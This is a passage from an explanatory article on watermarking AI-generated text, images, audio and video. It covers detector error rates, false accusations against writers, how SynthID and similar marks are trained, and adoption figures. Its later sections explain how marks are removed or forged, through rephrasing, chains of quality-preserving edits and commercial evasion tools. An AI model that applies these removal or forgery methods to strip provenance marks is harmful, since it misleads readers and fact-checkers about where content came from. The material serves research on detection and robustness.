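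They also propose a better detector that uses the same token scores as OpenAI's. Instead of adding up the scores, it counts how many tokens score above each of a series of levels and checks whether any level has too many. Its false positive rate holds for texts of any length, and its miss rate falls faster as texts get longer. The watermark stays the same, so OpenAI could in principle use such a detector on text that ChatGPT has already written.

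### Flags among a thousand essays

The chance that a flagged essay carries the mark can differ from the detection rate, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of tested essays that carry the mark. Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of marked essays and 1 percent of unmarked ones, and a school uses it to test 1,000 essays of 200 tokens. If 100 of the essays carry the mark, the detector flags 80 of them and about 9 of the other 900, so about 90 percent of its flags are right. If only 10 carry the mark, it flags 8 of them and about 10 of the other 990, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

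| Marked essays among 1,000 | Detection rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 400 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 80% | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| 100, with up to 25% of words replaced | 17% | 17 | 9 | 65% |

The general rule is that a flag multiplies the odds by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

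For unedited text the factor is 80/1 = 80. For heavily edited text, in the last row, it is only 17, so such editing hides most marked essays and makes the remaining flags less trustworthy.

A stricter threshold helps when marks are rare. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the detection rate would drop to roughly half on the same bell curve, and the school with 10 marked essays would get about 5 correct flags and 1 false one. But errors still accumulate with repeated use. At the 1 percent setting, a student who hands in 20 unmarked essays has an 18 percent chance of at least one false flag. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* says even 1 percent is unlikely to be good enough for education, and Southern cites OpenAI's 2024 remark that a low rate still produces many false positives across large volumes of text.

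Retesting a suspicious essay adds no evidence, because the same words and the same key give the same score. It is more useful to test other work by the same student, because a chance match in one essay doesn't make a match in the next more likely.

One advantage of a watermark detector over a classifier is that its false positives have almost nothing to do with how a person writes. The key's numbers look random to everyone without the key, so people who write plainly and people who write ornately run about the same risk of being falsely flagged. Goedecke points out that a person is far more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce its watermark.

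### Who wrote a marked text

Even when a detector correctly finds a watermark, the result can mislead about authorship, and with proofreading the risk depends on how much the model changes. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that Claude can leave a detectable mark on human writing that it has only proofread. Anthropic expects a few corrections to be too little to register. When a model copies a sentence, it has no choice of words, so only the corrections can carry evidence. Suppose Claude changes 20 tokens in a 400-token essay, each time choosing between two equally likely words. Under the Gumbel-max score, those changes add about 10 points to a total that varies by 20 through chance, which raises the probability of a flag from 1 percent to about 3 percent. If "proofread this" leads Claude to rephrase half the sentences, detection becomes much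 more likely, and the student may not have noticed the difference.

The EU's AI Act does not require a mark for standard editing such as grammar correction (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic still watermarks at the model level, so the same watermark applies to Claude's corrections as to everything else it writes.

Translation is the clearest case in which a detector correctly finds a watermark but the result can mislead. If a student drafts an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the watermark is at full strength because Claude chose every English word, but the argument, the examples and the order of the paragraphs are the student's. A summary is similar, except that the ideas belong to whoever wrote the original, and the summary may be too short for the detector to work well.

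Code usually carries less of the mark than prose, because a program breaks if a term is wrong. Anthropic expects the mark mainly where a choice is arbitrary, as in comments. Repeated lines weaken it further, since the detector ignores windows of text it has already counted. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence of who wrote a program.

If a user asks Claude to recite the Gettysburg Address, Claude produces every word, but Abraham Lincoln is still the author. The recitation carries almost no mark because each next word is fixed. Anthropic illustrates this with the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can follow. A journalist who quotes several paragraphs of Claude's prose in an article about chatbots, however, publishes marked text even though she wrote the article herself.

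Mixed authorship also weakens the signal. Suppose ChatGPT writes the first 200 tokens of a text and a person writes the next 200. On OpenAI's figures, a test of the first half alone finds the mark 80 percent of the time, but a test of the whole text finds it only about 47 percent of the time because the person's tokens add noise. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes a method for locating several marked regions inside a longer text. A detector that searches many stretches has more chances of a false match, so it needs a higher threshold. Even then, it can show only which paragraphs carry a mark, not whether the human co-author supplied the ideas for them.

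### Whether a mark identifies the user

Neither Anthropic's watermark nor OpenAI's carries information about the person who used the model. Anthropic says the mark and the key cannot be used to identify a user, an organisation or a chat. According to Rijo, OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds the mark and does not reveal the prompt or the conversation.

Researchers have built watermarks that encode a message, such as a user number, in the choice of words. A company could also give each user a separate key, but to identify the user it would have to test a passage against every key. With a million users and a false positive rate of 1 percent, about 10,000 keys would match by chance, so the company would need a far stricter threshold and therefore much longer texts. A company that keeps logs could instead look up which account received the passage.

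Style can reveal more about who wrote a text than either company's watermark. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, without web access or a list of candidates. It did best with people whose writing probably appeared often in its training data. Writers who worry that a watermark will expose them have more to fear from what they have already published under their own names.

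### Classifiers, which need no key

Early classifiers were inaccurate. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) introduced a program that identified 26 percent of the AI-written English texts in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the human-written ones. At those rates, if AI had written 100 of 1,000 essays, the program would have correctly flagged 26 essays and wrongly flagged 81. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023, less than six months after launch, because of its low accuracy.

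The best current classifiers are much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors and found that Pangram, a commercial program, almost never flagged human writing or missed AI text, even on most passages under 50 words. It was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5 percent without missing much AI text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also ranked Pangram first, among seven detectors. Originality.ai found more of the AI text than Pangram did but also flagged more human writing.

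General-purpose models can now detect AI-written text about as well as specialized detectors. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at the detector company Pangram, gave about 36,000 documents to several models with a simple prompt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each found 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts. Among 9,687 human texts, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

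Many tests report no false positives, but that means little if the sample is small. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a trial on ten articles that the Guild, an American writers' organisation, had published between 2020 and 2022. Pangram flagged none of them, while Sidekicker rated all ten as mostly AI-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human texts, and Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before large language models. The last column of the table gives the highest false positive rate at which a detector would still have a one in twenty chance of making no errors on a sample of that size.

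| Test of Pangram | Human texts | Wrongly flagged | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild, in The Decoder | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | 0 | 0.03% |

Only the largest of these tests shows that Pangram makes fewer false accusations than textGrain's detector at its 1 percent setting. On that evidence, a Pangram flag on a wholly AI-written English text is stronger evidence than a textGrain flag. The comparison favors Pangram somewhat, because the documents in that test averaged about 750 words and OpenAI's passages had 150 to 300. OpenAI can also calculate its detector's error rate from the key's numbers, whatever the text is about. Pangram's rate is measured on samples of human writing, so it may be higher for kinds of writing the samples lack.

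A detector's false positive rate also depends on which answers count as flags. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, on university application essays written before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and lower-confidence answers also counted as flags, and Pangram's was much higher when "mixed" labels counted.

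Text that a person wrote and a model revised is the hardest to classify. Karr and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite published abstracts to improve the prose. Of the rewritten abstracts, Pangram flagged 64 percent of the older ones and 80 percent of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent. After a commercial tool for evading detectors reworked the AI-revised texts, both programs flagged fewer than 4 percent. Karr and colleagues conclude that people who honestly use AI for editing run a greater risk of punishment than people who deliberately evade detection.

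Their experiment only partly supports this. The prompt asked for rewriting and for at least some changes, which goes well beyond correcting grammar, so many of the flags were right about who chose the words. Those flags were wrong only if the reader took them to mean that the author had not done the research. Desai and colleagues tried to measure this difference by asking models to judge separately who supplied the ideas and who wrote the prose. The judgment about ideas is closer to what a teacher wants to know, but GPT-6.1 Sol got it wrong 10 percent of the time.

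### Accusations against writers

Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* describes Claude users who feared, as soon as Anthropic announced its watermark, that readers would see the mark and assume AI had done all the work. One of them wrote of giving Claude instructions, context and "countless refinements". Another commenter replied that the only reason to object to watermarks is "to lie to people". Both can be right about different users, but a detector can't distinguish these cases because the mark looks the same on a carefully directed text as on one from a single lazy prompt.

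The Authors Guild warns that a false result can cost a writer contracts and reputation. It argues that skilled writers' work resembles the output of language models because the models learned from professional prose. Its own trial supports the warning for weak detectors, since ZeroGPT scored an obituary of Joan Didion as 66 percent AI. The argument applies less well to stronger detectors, since Pangram scored all ten professionally written articles as zero.

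In May 2026, critics accused a writer shortlisted for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and the magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it. The accusation of misconduct failed, and the story won the overall prize. In October, the writer Vauhini Vara accused the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing of using a language model, and the winner published a response. That case prompted Emily's *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), which examines what a detector's accuracy means for one particular text. Accuracy is an average over a test set, but the chance that a given story is AI-written also depends on how common AI writing is among comparable stories and on what else the judges know about its author.

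People who write in a second language risk being flagged for two reasons. Some classifiers mistake their prose for a model's, as Hamamoto noted. These writers also have more reason to use AI for translation and polishing, which leaves a real watermark and can raise a classifier's score. A watermark detector mostly avoids the first problem, because its chance errors hardly depend on style, but not the second. Karr and colleagues measured how often detectors flag AI-polished abstracts, but they did not test multilingual writers. They recommend that universities treat a flag as weak evidence and look at drafts, revision histories, disclosed use of AI and the student's own explanation of the work before imposing any penalty.

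## How marks are put into images, audio and video

Pictures and sound have more room for a hidden signal than text, because a program can slightly change a pixel or a sound wave but not a word. A minute of speech is about 200 tokens as text, but a recording of it at 16,000 values per second, a common rate for speech, contains 960,000 values. Developers can therefore mark a picture or recording after the model has finished it.

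A simple scheme shows how strong an invisible mark in a picture can be. A program uses the key to assign +1 or −1 at random to each pixel of a 1,000 by 1,000 grey picture, then adds these numbers to the brightness values, which run from 0 to 255. Nobody can see a change of one step. To check a picture, the detector subtracts the average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the result by that pixel's +1 or −1, and adds everything up. If brightness typically varies by 50 steps around its average, the total for an unmarked picture is near zero, with a standard deviation of 50 × √1,000,000 = 50,000. In a marked picture every pixel adds an extra 1, so the total is near 1,000,000, or 20 standard deviations above chance. On the same bell-curve scale, marked 200-token passages in OpenAI's text tests averaged about 3.2 standard deviations above chance.

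This scheme would fail in practice. If someone crops one column from the left edge, every pixel lines up with its neighbour's sign and the total falls back to about zero. JPEG compression also removes the kind of fine grain the scheme adds. Researchers have hidden signals in pixels and in the frequencies of a picture since the 1990s. According to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its image watermark, neural networks took over from about 2017 because they can learn signals that survive changes such as cropping and compression.

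### Training an encoder and a decoder

A learned watermark uses two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns one that looks the same but carries the mark. The decoder takes any picture and returns a score for whether the mark is present. Many designs also carry a message, a string of bits that the encoder writes and the decoder reads back. Developers train the two networks together by repeating these steps over a large collection of pictures:

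1. The encoder receives a picture and a random message, and changes the picture slightly to hold the message.
2. A program damages the marked picture at random. It may compress, crop, rotate or blur it, or lay a logo over it. With a recording, it may add the echo and noise that come from playing a clip in a room and recording it again.
3. The decoder receives the damaged picture and estimates each bit of the message. It also receives unmarked pictures, which it should score as unmarked.
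4. The training software computes one penalty for the visible difference between the original and the marked picture and another for the decoder's errors, then adjusts both networks a little to reduce the total.

Write x for the picture, c for the message, f for the encoder, g for the decoder and τ for the random damage. In simple form, training looks for the networks that make

λ · d(x, f(x, c)) + ℓ(g(τ(f(x, c))), c)

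as small as possible on average. The first term is the visibility loss, in which d measures how different the marked picture looks from the original. The second is the reading loss. For each bit, ℓ is usually −ln of the probability that the decoder gave to the correct value, so a pure guess costs 0.69 and a correct answer given with 99 percent confidence costs 0.01. The weight λ sets how much invisibility counts against readability. Gowal and colleagues write the same problem with a fixed limit instead of a weight: they minimise the reading loss while d stays below a threshold ε.

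Training, rather than an engineer, determines the watermark's pattern. The reading loss measures only how well the decoder recovers the mark after the file has been damaged, so training pushes the encoder towards changes that survive cropping and compression. The trained networks also serve much of the purpose of a secret key, because someone without the decoder doesn't know what to look for.

The networks are reliable only against the kinds of damage that their developers included. Gowal and colleagues found that earlier designs had left out ordinary changes such as small rotations, mirror flips and some kinds of noise. They listed 30 edits that anyone can make on a phone or in a social media app, and set the strength of each so that the picture remained usable.

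### Invisibility, strength and message length

A stronger change to the picture survives more damage but is easier to see. A longer message spreads the same faint change over more bits, so each bit is read less reliably. Designers can improve one of these properties by giving up some of another, or by using a better network.

SynthID-O, the version of Google's image watermark that partner companies can use, hides 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. In Google's tests, the decoder read 99.6 percent of the bits correctly after edits of random strength and 98.1 percent after edits at full strength. If errors were spread evenly, all 136 bits would be correct in about 57 percent of pictures after random-strength edits and about 7 percent after full-strength edits. A 32-bit message read with the same accuracy per bit would be fully correct in about 54 percent of pictures after full-strength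 edits. Real errors are probably concentrated in the most damaged pictures, so more messages survive than this calculation suggests, but it still shows why a long message needs extra bits that repeat part of its content.

Google trains detection and message reading as separate tasks for this reason. Rijo explains that a detector can find the watermark in a picture even when the message is too damaged to read. Google uses the message to tell apart the models and customers that share the watermark.

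Small changes are easier to see in black-and-white photographs, flat-coloured logos, pixel art and slow gradients than in a photograph of a crowd, which leaves little room for a mark. Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving nearly uniform pictures unmarked, because making the encoder handle them would weaken the mark in other pictures.

### Marks made during generation

Google adds its image watermark after the model has finished the picture. Other designs build the mark into generation. Some developers use a secret key to choose the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. The noise still looks random to anyone without the key, and the model turns it into a picture as usual. The detector runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then compares it with the key's pattern. In another design, Stable Signature, developers retrain the last stage of the image generator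 so that its pictures come out marked.

Marks made during generation can in theory leave quality unchanged, because the model could have produced each picture anyway. But they can reduce variety, much as a fixed key does in text, and that loss is very hard to measure. A mark added afterwards always alters the picture a little, but its developers can compare the same picture with and without the mark to measure the change.

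Google chose to add marks after generation mainly for practical reasons. It has many models and keeps replacing them, and building a mark into each one would require a separate detector for each, or one detector trained to recognise them all. A single encoder can handle every present and future model, and engineers can update it or switch it off without changing the models. Detection also has to be fast. Google expects detectors to run far more often than encoders, because search engines and social networks may come to check most of what people share, and running a diffusion process backwards for each picture takes a lot of computation. The drawback is that users have to wait for the encoder after the picture is finished, a delay Google aims to keep to a single-digit percentage of generation time.

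As with text watermarks, though, anyone who runs an open-weight model can skip a separate encoder.

### What Google's tests of SynthID-Image found

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O but published no comparable results for the version that Google uses on its own pictures. They marked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and applied the 30 edits at random strengths in one test and at maximum strength in another. They set the thresholds so that each detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of unmarked pictures on average after full-strength edits.

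The table shows the share of marked images that each system detected. InvisMark comes from Microsoft, TrustMark from Adobe, and WAM and Video Seal from Meta. StegaStamp is an older academic design. The last column covers only spatial edits, such as cropping and rotation, at full strength.

| System | Message length | Random strength | Full strength | Spatial edits, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
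| SynthID-O | 136 bits | 99.98% | 99.72% | 99.97% |
| WAM | 32 bits | 91% | 83% | 76% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 bits | 89% | 77% | 52% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 bits | 79% | 69% | 26% |
| StegaStamp | 100 bits | 72% | 67% | 16% |
| InvisMark | 100 bits | 70% | 60% | 50% |

A learned mark can survive some edits much better than others. StegaStamp's mark survived full-strength noise in every picture, but full-strength spatial edits in only about one in six. SynthID-O was weakest against several edits combined at full strength, but its detection rate was still 98 percent, compared with 56 percent for WAM.

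Part of SynthID-O's lead comes from the design of the test. Google chose the 30 edits and developed its own watermark against them, while the other systems were tested as released. The systems' message lengths also differ. A fairer ranking would need edits that none of the developers had seen, but test design alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 16 percentage points over the next best system at full strength.

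Google had people judge how visible the marks were, because automatic measures of picture quality missed obvious flaws. During development, team members looked at an original and a marked copy side by side and tried to pick the marked one. A version was usually acceptable only if their success rate was within 10 percentage points of the 50 percent expected from guessing. For the published comparison, outside raters looked for flaws in one picture at a time, as a normal user would see it. The pictures all came from Google's image generator, Imagen, and each system received 5,000 ratings of marked pictures and 5,000 of unmarked ones. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws and StegaStamp the most. With samples of that size, a difference of less than about two percentage points could be due to chance, so the test would detect a mark that often spoils pictures but could miss one that does so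 occasionally.

### From a score to a verdict

The decoder gives a score, and Google still has to decide what score counts as a detection. Many earlier systems calculated the threshold from a formula that treats each bit of an unmarked picture as a fair coin toss, an assumption that often fails in practice. Google compares the score with those of real pictures whose status it knows. If n unmarked pictures are in the comparison set, the chance of a score this high without a mark is

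p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If nine of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the picture under test, p is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 percent. Google makes the same comparison with a set of marked pictures. The system can give no verdict when the two comparisons are inconclusive, which lets Google limit both wrong detections and missed marks. These limits hold only as long as the pictures people submit resemble those in the comparison sets.

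A picture watermarked in 2023 carries that version of the watermark for as long as it exists, so each later detector has to read every earlier version as well. Gowal and colleagues therefore treat weaknesses in the encoder as more serious than weaknesses in the decoder, which Google can retrain at any time.

### Finding a cloned sentence in a recording

In speech, a few seconds can matter more than the rest of the recording. If someone inserts a four-second cloned sentence into a genuine ten-minute interview, the fake part is 0.7 percent of the recording, so a detector that gives one score for the whole file would probably miss it.

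*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024) describes AudioSeal, a watermark from Meta's researchers that deals with this by scoring every moment separately. As with pictures, one network adds a faint signal to the finished sound and another detects it. But here the training loss penalizes the detector for each point in time it labels wrongly, so the detector learns where a mark starts and stops as well as whether there is one. The finest resolution is a single sample, one value of the sound wave. In the doctored interview, the score would stay low, jump for four seconds and drop again.

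AudioSeal is trained with a loss based on auditory masking, the effect in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds close to it in time and pitch. The mark can therefore be stronger under a stressed vowel than in a pause. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that covers the same work, this loss makes the mark harder to hear.

AudioSeal's detector needs only one pass over the recording, which makes it up to a hundred times faster than earlier detectors and fast enough for a live stream. The watermark can also carry a message identifying the model that produced the voice, without weakening detection. In the developers' tests, AudioSeal detected nearly all marked speech after a wide range of edits and did far better than classifiers that look for signs of synthetic speech. That comparison favours AudioSeal because the classifiers,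 unlike AudioSeal, don't need the speech to be marked.

Google's SynthID also puts its mark in the sound wave itself, including in speech from the Gemini 3.5 Live Translate model. According to Google, the 2025 version of its checking tool showed which segments of a recording or areas of a picture it had found the mark in. The public version of October 2026 reports only whether it found a mark in the file, according to Engadget. That would be much less useful for the doctored interview, because a "yes" for the whole file could make listeners distrust the genuine ten minutes too.

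### Video, frame by frame

A ten-second video at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, and running a watermark encoder on each at full size takes a lot of computing. Video is also compressed more harshly than still images. A video codec, the program that shrinks the file, stores a complete frame only now and then and records the rest mostly as movements and differences from neighbouring frames. It discards faint detail that changes from frame to frame, which can include an invisible mark.

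*Video Seal* (2024) presents a watermark that Meta released with its code and models. To reduce computation, it adapts an image watermark to video by computing the change for only some frames and reusing it on neighbouring ones, a method called temporal watermark propagation. If each change were used for four frames, the ten-second clip would need 75 runs of the encoder instead of 300. The developers report that Video Seal withstands compression combined with cropping or rotation better than strong rivals. Its weaker results in Google's table come from tests on still photographs, which it was not mainly designed for.

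Google's video watermark builds on its image and audio marks. Google DeepMind says SynthID marks every frame of a generated video. A detector can combine evidence from the whole clip. If the errors in each frame were independent, averaging 300 frames would cut the noise about 17-fold. The real gain is smaller, because neighbouring frames look alike and compression damages them in similar ways.

The soundtrack carries its own mark. Rijo describes how Gemini's checking tool can report, for example, a watermark in the audio between the tenth and twentieth seconds and none in the pictures. That result could come from a real film clip with a synthetic voice laid over part of it. An AI-made clip with a real song on its soundtrack would show a watermark only in the pictures.

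### From a test with a few customers to 180 billion items

SynthID began in August 2023 as a trial for a limited number of Google Cloud customers using Imagen (Google DeepMind, 2023). The table shows Google's own counts since then. The May 2026 figures appear in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google’s SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026), and the October figures in Infobae's *Google abre a todo el público su detector SynthID* (2026).

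| Date | Marked so far | Use of the checking tools |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 10 billion items of all kinds | Limited test |
| May 2026 | Over 100 billion images and videos, 60,000 years of audio | 50 million checks so far in the Gemini app |
| October 2026 | Over 180 billion images and videos, 240,000 years of audio | Over 1 million checks a day across Search, Gemini and Chrome |

Between May and October, the total grew by about 570 million images and videos a day, and Google marked about 11 million hours of audio a day. These rates are rough because Google publishes round numbers. People and programs checked about one file for every 570 new ones.

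Several other companies adopted the watermark in 2026. OpenAI added it to images on 19 May and to supported audio on 31 July, both including output from its API. Nvidia uses it on video from Cosmos, a family of models that simulate physical scenes. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, and Kakao also signed up. When competitors share a watermark, people can check all of their output in one place, as long as the detector recognises every company's marks. Google DeepMind's list of partners whose output its public detector recognises does not include ElevenLabs, though the list may be incomplete.

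### What journalists and fact-checkers found

Fact-checkers already rely on these marks. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, and the University of Westminster studied 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers saw a watermark in 36 of them, about a third. Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* rates watermarks as the strongest evidence of origin in the study. The sample ends two months before OpenAI adopted SynthID, so the share may be higher now. The sample also includes only fakes that fact-checkers had noticed and investigated. Audio-only fakes remained especially hard to verify.

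In July 2026, a false picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell spread while he was largely out of public view after a hospital stay. People had taken screenshots of it and reposted it on several platforms, but Google's SynthID watermark was still readable and showed that the picture was AI-made, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

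Other checks went wrong, at first because people had to run them through a chatbot. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini several times about an image of a person crying that the White House had posted on X. Gemini first answered that the image contained markers of Google's AI tools, but in the third test it answered that Google's AI had not made the image. In July, Lead Stories (2026), an American fact-checking site, found that Gemini could miss a watermark if the user had uploaded an unmarked file earlier in the same chat. Google fixed this, and Lead Stories confirmed the fix in its own tests. The second failure depended on the order of the conversation, which suggests that the fault was in the chatbot and not the watermark. The cause of the first is less clear. The detector website that Google opened to everyone in October avoids the problem because it does not use the chatbot.

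The most serious result is that watermark detectors probably produce false positives for images as well as text. Full Fact (2026) reported on 21 October that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the detector, and its result for the images changed to "Unsure". The denials could be mistaken, since an aide could have used an AI tool to tidy up a photograph without telling anyone. But "Unsure" is the expected result for scores close to the threshold, and a clear watermark would be unlikely to produce it.

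Five images do not establish an error rate, and even a low rate would produce cases like these. At the 0.1 percent rate that Gowal and colleagues used in their tests, a million checks a day would wrongly flag about 500 files if half carried no mark. Google's threshold may be stricter. Photographs of politicians probably get checked more than most, so errors in them are more likely to be noticed.

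### Why OpenAI also uses credentials and visible labels

OpenAI pairs SynthID with content credentials because credentials carry more detail than the watermark but are easier to lose. If OpenAI's mark holds as much as SynthID-O, its 136 bits are only just enough to spell "Made with ChatGPT", while a credential's manifest can hold a full editing history.

OpenAI's checking tool reports the watermark and the credentials separately. If it finds only a watermark, the file may be a screenshot. If it finds only credentials, the picture may have been too simple to hold a watermark or may have been heavily edited. The tool reads images, audio files and PDFs. EBU Spotlight, a service for journalists from the European Broadcasting Union, notes that the tool cannot check OpenAI's videos.

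Those videos, made with OpenAI's Sora, carried a visible mark instead of an invisible one, along with content credentials. A visible mark immediately warns people who scroll past a clip and would never upload it to a checking site. But it covers part of the picture, and software can now remove such marks automatically. Gowal and colleagues consider them ineffective for that reason.

Some companies make the visible mark on still images optional. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, put a row of coloured squares in the corner of each picture and let users remove it. Since August 2026, Google has let users remove the visible mark from AI content, while SynthID stays in place (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*).

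Platforms can detect the hidden signal and show viewers a visible label. YouTube uses SynthID and content credentials to apply its AI labels automatically, and uploaders cannot change labels applied this way, according to Rijo. On a platform that does not read the marks, viewers get no warning unless someone checks the file.

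## How marks are lost, removed or forged

AI-made content can reach a detector without a mark because ordinary handling destroyed the mark, someone removed it on purpose, or the model never added one. Someone can also forge a mark by putting a developer's mark on content that the developer's model did not make.

| What happened | Example | Detector's result |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental loss | A newspaper's translator puts an article by Claude into Polish | No mark |
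| Deliberate removal | A student has an essay by ChatGPT reworded to avoid detection | No mark |
| Never marked | Someone runs an open-weight model that adds no mark | No mark |
| Forgery | Someone copies an image generator's mark onto a news photograph | Mark found |

The detector gives the same answer in the first three cases, so nobody can tell from the result whether someone tried to hide something. The difference between accidental and deliberate removal matters more to the people who design watermarks. A social network compresses every picture in much the same way, whether or not it carries a mark, so Google could list common edits and train SynthID to withstand them. But someone who wants to remove a mark can look for a change that the designers left out.

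### What a claim of robustness says

Developers often call a watermark robust, but the word means little until they say which changes they have in mind and how much damage they allow. A complete claim has this form:

detection rate after change t ≥ d, for every t in T with Q(t(x)) ≥ Q(x) − γ

Here x is a marked item, T is the set of changes, Q is a quality score, and γ is the largest allowed loss of quality. γ matters because anyone can remove a mark by ruining the content, for example by turning a picture entirely black. The claim also needs a false positive rate, since a detector that flags everything would find every damaged mark.

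In SynthID's image tests, T is Google's list of 30 edits. In OpenAI's synonym tests on textGrain, T is replacing up to a quarter of the words with synonyms. A good result on one set of edits is weak evidence of a good result on another, as StegaStamp's uneven results showed.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark weak if it resists only a stated set of changes, and strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible if a few assumptions hold.

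### The impossibility argument

The proof has four premises.

1. The attacker can judge quality. Given a prompt and an answer, the attacker can tell whether a changed answer is at least as good as the original. Zhang and colleagues reason that checking an answer is no harder than writing one, so a model that can write good answers can also grade them.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that sometimes keep the quality. Most of the changes may fail. If only one in ten succeeds, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts.
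3. A long enough chain of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other, and its end point does not depend on where it began. Mathematicians say that such a random walk "mixes".
4. The detector has a low false positive rate. For any given text, only a small share of the possible keys would produce a match by chance.

Suppose an attacker starts from a marked essay, makes small random changes and keeps only those that leave the essay at least as good. By the third premise, the essay eventually has no connection with the one the model wrote. The key influenced only the original, so the final essay is also independent of the key. The detector therefore treats it like any text written without the key and flags it no more often than its false positive rate allows. The chance that the mark is gone is roughly

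(1 − f) · (1 − e)

where f is the false positive rate and e measures how much the current essay still depends on the original. As the chain grows longer, e shrinks exponentially. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, the chance approaches 99 percent. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees only about half of this, because it applies the third premise only to answers of at least median quality.

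The attacker does not need the key or any knowledge of the watermark's design. The final essay can also differ in meaning from the original, as long as it would earn the same grade, so the task is easier than paraphrasing, which has to preserve meaning.

The second premise, that an output can be changed without losing quality, fails for some prompts. If a prompt asks for the answer to a system of equations with only one solution, in a fixed format, any change makes the answer worse. But the model also has no choice about what to write, so it can't embed a watermark. Zhang and colleagues argue from this that better models will favour attackers, because a user can add conditions to a prompt until few good answers remain, and a model that can satisfy all of them has little freedom left to embed a watermark.

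The theorem gives the attacker's work in multiples of the mixing time, the number of steps in the chain after which the starting point no longer matters. It does not specify the mixing time, which could be short for a paragraph and impractically long for a film.

### Text, images and long video

The premises hold best for text. Zhang and colleagues had a language model continue news articles by 200 tokens under three watermark designs, then ran a version of their attack. The green-list watermark's average score fell from 6.2 standard deviations above chance to 1.6, and the other two fell from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. A detector with a threshold of about 1.6 would wrongly flag 5 percent of unmarked texts, so the attack had weakened the marks but not completely removed them. OpenAI's model GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 to +1, and its ratings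 averaged between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight preference for the originals.

The model that made the small changes was much weaker than the one that wrote the text. When the weaker model wrote 40 continuations by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked version every time, so the attack depended on the quality check. That check measured general quality, which is not enough for every purpose. A student whose essay has to be accurate about a particular novel needs a stricter check, which would reject more changes.

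The evidence for images is thinner. Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on two image watermarks, and the average probability that a match had arisen by chance rose from less than 0.002 percent to 6 percent for one and 21 percent for the other. GPT-4 again slightly preferred the originals. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary because the model that made the changes was not much weaker than the models that made the images.

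They did not test video, where the first two premises are harder to satisfy. A small random change to one frame appears as a flicker, so the attacker has to make matching changes in many frames. A judge has to assess movement and sound as well as each picture. Every step also takes more computation, because even a short clip has hundreds of frames. These obstacles are practical, and they will shrink as models get better at editing and judging video.

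Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks are useful for keeping AI text out of training data, tracing exact copies, and making cheating or misinformation harder. The value of a weak watermark depends on whom the detector is meant to catch. If one user in twenty removes the mark and a detector finds 95 percent of the remaining marks, it finds about 90 percent of the AI-made items. That is enough for a search engine that wants to label most AI pictures, but it helps much less against a propaganda office, which is likely to remove the mark.

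### What removal costs in recent tests

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured removal and forgery by attackers without access to a detector. The tests used up to 1,000 marked answers, averaging 360 tokens, and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Watermark | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by changing a tenth of the text | Forgery by rephrasing | Forgery by changing a tenth of the text |
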